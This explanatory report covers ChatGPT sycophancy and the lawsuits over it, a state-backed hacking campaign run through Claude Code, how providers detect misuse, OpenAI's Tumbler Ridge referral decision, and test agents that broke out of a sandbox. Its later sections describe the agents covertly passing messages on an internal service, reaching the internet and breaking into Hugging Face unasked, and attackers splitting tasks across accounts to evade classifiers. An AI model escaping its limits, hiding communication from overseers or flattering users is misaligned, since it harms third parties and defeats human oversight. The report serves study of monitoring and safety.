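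| 80% | 0.06% | 0.013% | 100,000 |

Even a false positive rate of 0.06% would mean that most of the flagged users were flagged by mistake. OpenAI may already have corrected its estimates for such errors, but it didn't say so. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

They also count people in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. To estimate harm, an outsider would at least need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it didn't give the rates themselves. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 40% to 14%.

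Experts don't fully agree on which responses are bad. Clinicians who rated the same answers reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. A model that scores above 90% on an automated test therefore meets one version of a standard that psychiatrists and psychologists often disagree about.

### What outsiders say OpenAI missed

The rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, which was less sycophantic but not necessarily safe. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* pointed out that people had already described ChatGPT reinforcing their delusions before the April update, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew how often this happened. As with Michigan's sepsis model, the sudden change drew more attention than the older problem.

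US states have since taken the matter to court, starting with Florida, which sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm whatever users tell it, because longer conversations bring in more subscriptions and training data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate suits on October 14, alleging that OpenAI ignored whistleblowers' warnings and tested its models too little. California sued in November, and its claims include deceptive statements about safety, as KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

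Florida relies partly on outside research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had persuaded Brooks that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Those figures describe only one man, whose case became known because it went so badly. The Washington Post examined 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This sample covers far more people, but the ratio doesn't measure sycophancy directly, since "yes" is often the right answer.

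Some of Florida's allegations fit the April update poorly. The state accuses OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into a week, but that allegation concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Florida also links OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" to several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint's dates, he died no later than mid-April 2025, before OpenAI released the update that the admission described, so the update can't have contributed to his death. If sycophancy contributed, it was already present in an earlier version, and rolling back the update would not have removed it.

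OpenAI did not immediately comment on Florida's suit. In a reply quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it told the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections many rival products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. According to the same article, OpenAI is expected to argue in court that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. The October 2025 estimates can't show whether that is true, because they don't track individuals over time. A group of Attorneys General had earlier written to 13 firms, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, about sycophantic chatbots.

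The sharpest disagreement is over intent. OpenAI describes the sycophancy of April 2025 as a mistake that its tests missed, while Florida describes sycophancy in general as a feature that OpenAI wanted. If Florida is right, better monitoring would have changed little, because the company would have seen an agreeable model as a success. Internal records may help resolve this. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 states served OpenAI on June 12, 2026, with a subpoena that covers sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI is cooperating.

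## A hacking campaign found in Claude Code traffic

A model that answers well can still cause harm if its user wants to break into other people's computers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code against large companies and government agencies. Nurses complained about the sepsis alerts, and users complained about Claude's degraded answers and ChatGPT's flattery, but someone misusing a model has no reason to complain, and the victims may never learn that an AI model was involved. The provider is often the only organisation that can see the misuse as it happens, but it has to find a few conversations among millions.

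### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers chose the targets and built the software in which Claude ran. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

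Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account of the same campaign, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target, such as whether to move from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The percentage depends on what counts as work. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in that example. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software, which people did. The estimate covers tactical work, so it presumably excludes building the software. Claude also invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

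Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its hacking-detection classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

Anthropic published its findings on November 13, about two months after the detection, and corrected an error the next day. The shorter account had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. At the peak, Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The difference matters for detection because thousands of requests per second from one group would stand out at almost any provider. Several per second is too fast for a human hacker but ordinary for a company whose software calls a model automatically.

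### The missing first signal

Anthropic hasn't published what first alerted it. The full report's only hint is that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The company has several systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers and YARA rules, which search for known patterns of text or code. One of these systems prompted an immediate human investigation, but Graham didn't say which.

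Other providers would know what to build if they knew what triggered the alert. If a classifier flagged a single request, checking requests one at a time can work, though perhaps only after many have been missed. If the alert came from a pattern over several days, checks on individual requests probably failed. If a rule recognised a familiar hacking tool, a group with unfamiliar tools might have continued for much longer. Anthropic also hasn't said how many accounts the group used, or whether reviewers had dismissed earlier alerts.

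At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the group was well resourced and had split the attack into parts that each looked harmless on their own. Two weeks is a long time for an attack of this kind, since in another of Anthropic's examples Claude needed two to six hours to get into a database and copy its contents. The real delay may have been longer, because the two weeks are counted from the first activity Anthropic could confirm. The investigation took another ten days, so some accounts could have stayed active for more than three weeks.

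### Doubts about the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Without these indicators, defenders can't determine whether the same group attacked them too, as Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. A chemical company without such an agreement had to hope that Anthropic would identify it as a victim and contact it.

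Critics also questioned how much the AI had contributed. Beaumont said the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt" in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

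Anthropic has a commercial interest, since its report also recommends AI for defence, but it was also admitting that spies had used its product successfully. The critics mostly dispute how autonomous the attacks were and how useful the report is, rather than whether Anthropic caught real hackers. Their complaint about missing detail is fair, because outsiders can't use the public evidence to check how autonomous the attacks were or whether the hackers were real.

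### The same methods in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic released it on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic says that the method it described in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download similar software.

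One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, a group could carry out more than 100 intrusions in two weeks, one after another. Detection as slow as it was for GTG-1002 would therefore protect hardly anyone from such a group, although it could still cut a long campaign short.

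The new report partly addresses Beaumont's complaint, because it gives indicators of compromise for many of the cases. But it gives little detail about what first alerted Anthropic to the misuse. For most of the influence and weapons cases, Anthropic credits only "internal investigations" or "internal detections". Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't show what share of all misuse it catches.

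### Layers of monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers combine fast and slow checks. Real-time classifiers screen prompts and answers. Flagged conversations go to more powerful classifiers, which can take longer. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for problems that the real-time classifiers missed.

A real-time classifier has to use little compute, because it runs on every request, and be quick, because a user is waiting. It can stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it. A blocked request can also be worth investigating. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research involved altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic looked into who was asking and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries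 where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The discovery had limited effect because the operator was back within days of the ban.

Slower review can cover a whole conversation. This is important for subjects like biology, where the same question may come from someone developing a vaccine or someone developing a weapon. Reviewers can also examine all the activity on an account, or on several accounts that seem to belong to the same people.

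Providers also detect misuse through tips from outsiders. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report this way. OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake political posts in Kenya. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how often tips matter, but they show that even a provider with access to the conversations can need help noticing misuse.

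### Finding new kinds of misuse with Clio

A classifier finds the kinds of harm that its developers trained it to find. To learn what else people are doing with Claude, Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, reduces the process to these steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
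2. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. A model summarises each remaining cluster.
5. Another model grades the summary for privacy from 1, for one that contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for one with only general details.

An analyst can then see, without reading anyone's messages, that thousands of people are making similar requests. This could reveal a type of misuse that nobody had thought to look for.

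The rule that protects privacy in the third step also hides rare misuse. Suppose that 100 dangerous conversations a day fall into ten types, with ten conversations in each. Every cluster then has fewer than 50 conversations, so Clio discards them all. Clio would miss a lone attacker with a few accounts for the same reason. It is therefore better suited to detecting widespread abuse, such as spam from hundreds of fake accounts, than a small group of spies.

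### Why single requests reveal so little

Anthropic says that each task GTG-1002 gave Claude appeared legitimate on its own. IT staff often check which services a server is running or whether a password works. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, do the same. That permission separates a tester from a criminal, and a model can't verify it from the request.

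A simple calculation shows how weak evidence can add up across an account. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other customers to make a certain kind of request. Each such request then doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker:

odds after n requests = (1 / 100,000) × 2ⁿ

After one request, the odds that the user is an attacker are 1 to 50,000, and nobody would investigate. After 20 requests, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of an attacker. If the attacker spreads those 20 requests over ten accounts, each account makes only two, and its odds are 1 to 25,000. The provider can recover the 10 to 1 odds only by linking the accounts.

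The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that each request is independent evidence. A penetration tester makes the same kinds of request all day for one innocent reason, so the twentieth request adds very little evidence of an attack. The pattern across requests is better evidence. GTG-1002 targeted several unrelated organisations at once and then sorted through their private data for intelligence value, which is hard to explain as a security test.

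Graham testified that GTG-1002 used many accounts, each handling parts of the attacks on different targets. Checking accounts one by one might therefore have missed the campaign as well. Later cases also involved many accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 to produce fake news. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of fewer than 860 per account, which a busy coding tool could also produce. Anthropic says it tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them individually.

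Models themselves are worse at recognising misuse when it is split into small pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the same person spread the work over smaller sessions.

Linking accounts can also produce false matches. Two customers may share an office network or a reseller and have nothing else in common, so a provider that bans every account in a linked group will sometimes ban innocent people.

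### The base-rate problem

Because misuse is rare, most of what a misuse classifier flags is harmless, but a second stage of checking can remove many of the false alarms. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious misuse. Its first classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A second stage, which checks only what the first one flagged, has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

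| | Misuse flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | About 86 | 100 | 46% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review a conversation, the first classifier alone creates about 1,680 hours of work a day, enough for 210 full-time reviewers. The second stage reduces this to 31 hours, which four people can manage. But about 14 of the 100 real cases never reach a reviewer, because the first classifier misses five and the second stage wrongly clears nine or ten.

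The weak point in this calculation is the second stage's false positive rate. The first classifier already flagged the 10,000 harmless conversations as suspicious, so they will include many conversations with penetration testers, crime novelists and virologists. If the second stage clears 80% of them instead of 99%, reviewers get 2,000 false alarms and precision falls to about 4%. A bigger model reading the same text may well make the same mistakes. A second stage that also uses the account's history has a better chance of avoiding them, because the first classifier lacked that information.

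A provider could also make the first classifier more sensitive. Suppose this raises its recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 1%. After the second stage, reviewers would get about 89 real cases and 1,000 false ones, which is three or four more real cases and 900 more false alarms than before. The extra detections don't justify that many false alarms for phishing emails, but they may for biological weapons. Anthropic has made a similar choice with its recent models, which restrict a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses.

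Blocking an answer and banning an account also need different standards, because a customer whose answer is wrongly blocked is annoyed but can rephrase the question, while wrongly banning a company's account could stop its software from working. It makes sense to let a low-precision classifier block answers in the most dangerous areas, but to have a person review the evidence before closing an account.

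### What providers cannot see

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would expect state hackers to build something in-house rather than use Claude, and suspected that GTG-1002 wanted people to notice. That is speculation, but she has identified a real bias in provider reports, which mostly describe attackers who were careless, needed the best models, or didn't mind being discovered.

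Some attackers use both kinds of model. A researcher in China who built software for suppressing air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets also built a simulation toolkit that didn't depend on Claude. Anthropic could ban these users, but it couldn't see or stop the work they did without Claude.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can search past conversations for patterns. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but users of the platform continued to reach Claude through partners with such agreements.

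Stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense, can hide an attacker's requests among a legitimate customer's. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The provider records the requests but attributes them to the customer. If a company sends 50,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500, the account's traffic grows by only 1%. The company may be more likely than the provider to notice, because it gets the bill.

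An operation can also involve several providers, none of which sees all of it. One network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for tasks such as handling images. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. Sharing information this way is the obvious remedy, as OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows, but it happens only after at least one provider has noticed something.

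Anthropic also can't see most of what happens outside the model. It can see someone write a thousand fake posts, but it has to rely on social networks or outside researchers to find out whether anyone read them. Social networks usually see the posts only once they are circulating.

### The privacy objection

The provider in the example scans 10 million conversations a day to find 86 cases of misuse. People discuss their illnesses, marriages and legal problems with chatbots, and most of them have done nothing to justify suspicion. Reviewers open 186 conversations, 100 of which are innocent.

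Defenders of monitoring can reply that reviewers open only about one conversation in 54,000. This is a good answer to the fear that employees are reading everyone's chats, but not to objections to the scanning itself, or to the fear that a provider could later use the same tools to look for something other than serious crime.

Summaries like Clio's avoid showing individual conversations to analysts, but they carry some risk. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's own paper, acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages, especially if the stages fail on the same conversations. If two stages each miss 10% of identifying details, 1% get through when the failures are independent, but 10% get through when both stages miss the same details. A summary can also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. Anthropic says its tests suggest that such problems are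 unlikely, and that it regularly audits the protections.

Investigations can expose people who never chose to use the provider. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had fed conversations from Xiaomi's own AI models into Claude to produce training data. The conversations contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people, who had no reason to think Anthropic would receive this information. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries because it doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm. That was considerate, but it depended on Anthropic's own judgement.

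Zero-retention agreements protect privacy the most, but they also hinder detection the most. One compromise would be to store only the conversations that a real-time classifier flags. This would preserve the evidence of openly harmful requests while storing almost no one else's conversations. But it would also delete the harmless-looking requests that made up most of a campaign like GTG-1002, so a reviewer would lose the pattern needed to recognise it.

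## An account OpenAI banned but did not report: Tumbler Ridge

A provider that finds a worrying conversation still has to decide what to do about it. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but decided not to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the north of the province. A better classifier would not have changed how OpenAI handled the account, because the company had already found it.

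### From the ban to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26 that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. According to the letter, the reviewers banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but didn't refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

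OpenAI has also confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to the Toronto news channel CP24 (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees took part in the debate, and that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence.

The user then opened another account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed this user. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the new account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed the account to the police. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

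| Step | Banned account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged | Yes, in June 2025 | OpenAI didn't connect it to the banned user |
| Reviewed | Yes, by staff | Not before the shooting |
| Reported to police | Not before the shooting | Not before the shooting |

OpenAI's detection chain worked until the decision to escalate. In June 2025, the company declared a breach of its usage policy and banned the account. The ban protected its product from the user but did nothing to protect other people from her. Under the OECD's definition, the case was not yet an AI incident because no harm had occurred.

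### The dispute over who decided

Thirty lawsuits filed on September 2, 2026, describe the decision differently. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

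OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and public relations played no part. The statements Bond quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

If the plaintiffs are right, who had the authority to apply the threshold mattered more than how strict it was, whereas on OpenAI's account the threshold itself was the problem. A court may be able to determine which account is correct from internal records.

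### How the imminence test failed

Sources differ slightly in how they word OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and O'Leary's letter, which is OpenAI's own document, also uses "and". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes OpenAI as requiring a "credible or imminent" plan. A detailed plan for an attack next year is credible but not imminent, while a vague threat to hurt someone tonight may be imminent but not credible. OpenAI would refer both users to the police under the "or" wording and neither under the "and" wording.

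An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. There may not even have been a definite plan in June 2025. US prosecutors have charged an alleged accomplice and say the pair's messages about preparing the attack began in November 2025.

Banning the account also made it harder for OpenAI to notice if the danger became imminent, because a ban either ends the user's conversations or moves them to an account the company doesn't know about. A company that bans a user over possible violence may not get a later chance to refer the case, so it has to decide whether to refer it at the time of the ban, or be very good at recognising people who come back.

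OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss its "target, means, and timing", and that OpenAI would refer the same account if it were discovered today. The admission is important, but it is easy to make about a user who went on to kill eight people. It would mean more if OpenAI published how many other banned accounts meet the new criteria.

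### Choosing a threshold

To use invented numbers, suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 15 of the banned users will later attack someone. Reviewers can't tell which 15, but they can sort the accounts by how serious the conversations look.

| Rule for referral | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Extra referrals per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
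| Credible and imminent | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Credible, whether or not imminent | 1,000 | 11 | 150 |
| Any account banned for violent content | 10,000 | 15 | 2,250 |

The strict rule misses ten of the 15 attackers. Dropping the imminence requirement finds six of them but adds 894 referrals of people who would never have attacked anyone. Referring every banned account finds the other four but adds another 8,996 such referrals.

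A referral is worth making if

p × e × H > W

where p is the chance that the user will attack, e is the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H is the harm of an attack and W is the average harm a referral does. If police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about, each extra referral under the middle rule has a 1 in 300 chance of preventing one. The middle rule is then better than the strict one if an attack is more than 300 times as bad as an unnecessary visit from the police. For a mass shooting, it surely is.

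Under the broadest rule, the chance falls to 1 in 4,500. A mass shooting may still be more than 4,500 times as bad as a typical police visit, but a few visits go much worse than that, for example when armed officers confront someone in a mental health crisis. The formula also leaves out people who never get a police visit but stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear one. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If fear of the police made 1% of them keep quiet, 12,000 people a week would lose whatever help ChatGPT gives them, such as a helpline number.

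That last effect is the hardest to measure, and it depends on what people believe about the rule as much as on the rule itself. A company that reports only credible threats could still scare off users who think it reports everyone.

### The case for wider reporting

The best argument for reporting more cases is that the police can combine a company's information with their own. An OpenAI reviewer who sees disturbing messages cannot find out whether their author owns a gun. In Tumbler Ridge, the RCMP had been to the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. Within the two years before the attack, officers had also seized firearms there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them. The police knew this history but had not seen the conversations with ChatGPT. A company that waits until its own evidence is conclusive may therefore report too late.

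This doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police already had reasons for concern, and a report about messages from June might just have been added to their file. But it could also have affected their decision about the guns, depending on when they made that decision.

Supporters of wider reporting also don't trust the company to judge what to report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine these companies' safety systems. He contrasted self-regulation with a requirement to report violent threats. Reporting a user can bring bad publicity and upset other customers, while the benefit goes to strangers, so a company that sets its own rules may well report too little. This argument holds even if OpenAI is right that public relations had no influence on its decision in June 2025.

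### The case against it

Geist, whose article first appeared in the Globe and Mail, argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. A conversation with a chatbot is often closer to a diary than to a public threat. People write crime fiction, describe intrusive thoughts that horrify them, or say angry things they would never act on. A threat sent to its target at least shows that the writer wants someone to hear it, but a message to a chatbot may reveal much less about the writer's intent.

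A legal duty to report could also lead companies to report too much. If a company faces large penalties for failing to report a case and none for reporting an innocent person, its safest choice is to report almost everything. The police would then have to find the real threats among many more reports. Companies with users in many countries would also need rules for places where the police are a danger to the person reported.

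Transparency is a real alternative to a reporting duty only if companies publish enough to show whether their thresholds work. Without identifying anyone, they could publish the number of accounts that human reviewers checked for violence, the number they referred to police and what the police found. Those figures could replace the invented numbers in the table. OpenAI promised Canada "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

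On present evidence, the middle rule looks best. Requiring a threat to be credible protects most people who are writing fiction or venting, and dropping the requirement that it be imminent would catch cases the company won't get another chance to review. Sending referrals to police staff trained in threat assessment would also help, since dispatching a patrol car is a poor way to follow up an ambiguous conversation.

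### A duty to warn

California's Supreme Court ruled in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays TechCrunch's reporting that the company told federal courts on December 7 that its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

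The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist knows the patient and has clinical training, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no person reads most of their conversations. But in this case people did read the conversations and considered whether to call the police. OpenAI also said in an April 2026 blog post that it notifies law enforcement of imminent and credible risks to others. The plaintiffs can argue that a company that takes on this job should do it with reasonable care.

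Even if the courts gave OpenAI a therapist's duty, it might not cover this account. A duty limited to threats against an identifiable person is in one respect narrower than OpenAI's own threshold, which, as quoted, doesn't require a named victim. Much would depend on what the user wrote before the ban.

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This supports its claim that the chatbot's safeguards were working, but the company might also have used the refusals as a signal. Some of the exchanges must have been on the new account, because OpenAI says that the shooter complained about updates from autumn 2025, after the ban. A monitor that counted refusals per account might have flagged the new account even if OpenAI did not know whose it was.

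### What OpenAI and Canada did next

In her letter, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds the automated systems use to flag violence. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

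If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 10, it could have found the account again by applying them to users it had already banned. New criteria normally apply only to new cases, unless someone reviews the old ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have a year of flagged messages reassessed. Solomon later said OpenAI would do this, but a company spokesperson didn't specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

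Canada's federal ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its protocols quickly. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported in February that they planned to use two bills, on privacy and online harms. In public statements, Sharma and Glumac (2026), then British Columbia's attorney general and minister of state for AI, also pressed the federal government for laws on online harms and AI. A law that made companies tell the police about dangerous users would differ from the laws that make AI developers report incidents to regulators, because the company would have to name a customer who may have done nothing illegal.

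Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in the spring, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. Families of seven victims sued in April, and new filings in September brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). In mid-September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A few days later, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province had also sued.

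The public may soon be able to read the conversations. On December 3, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal them. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the logs selectively. The logs can show how specific the threats were before the ban, but not who at OpenAI decided against a referral.

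British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has also ordered an inquest, a public hearing before a jury of five to seven people who can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest will consider the role of AI. The coroner's office normally begins its own investigation after the police finish theirs, and the RCMP was still investigating in December.

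## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

The hackers in GTG-1002 chose their targets and directed Claude at them. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack on machines it believed it had cut off from the internet. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude had also broken into real companies' systems, as early as January. Both companies found out late, even though they had detailed records of what the agents did and didn't have to pick them out from millions of customers.

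### The warnings OpenAI had

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without the safeguards that protect its public products, to find the limit of what a model can do. Each agent works on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could install software from a shared internal service, and in May 2026 some agents in training began using that service to leave one another messages.

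The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how often its staff came across the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and tests continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could go on |
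| July 5 | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents | OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped ExploitGym |
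| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents got into Hugging Face's production servers on July 11, two weeks after the June 27 alert. The alert had worked, and responders had found the right test and even the message board. The response failed only when on-call staff decided that nothing needed to stop.

Stopping the test in June might not have been enough, since OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July and then restarted them. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or its importance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. So the leaders repaired what looked like a compromised piece of software. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

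The alert of July 19 was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems and had nothing to do with Hugging Face either. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might have worked out the source on its own, but on July 16 it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

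OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but the account omitted the earlier ones. OpenAI disclosed them in its August report, as Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

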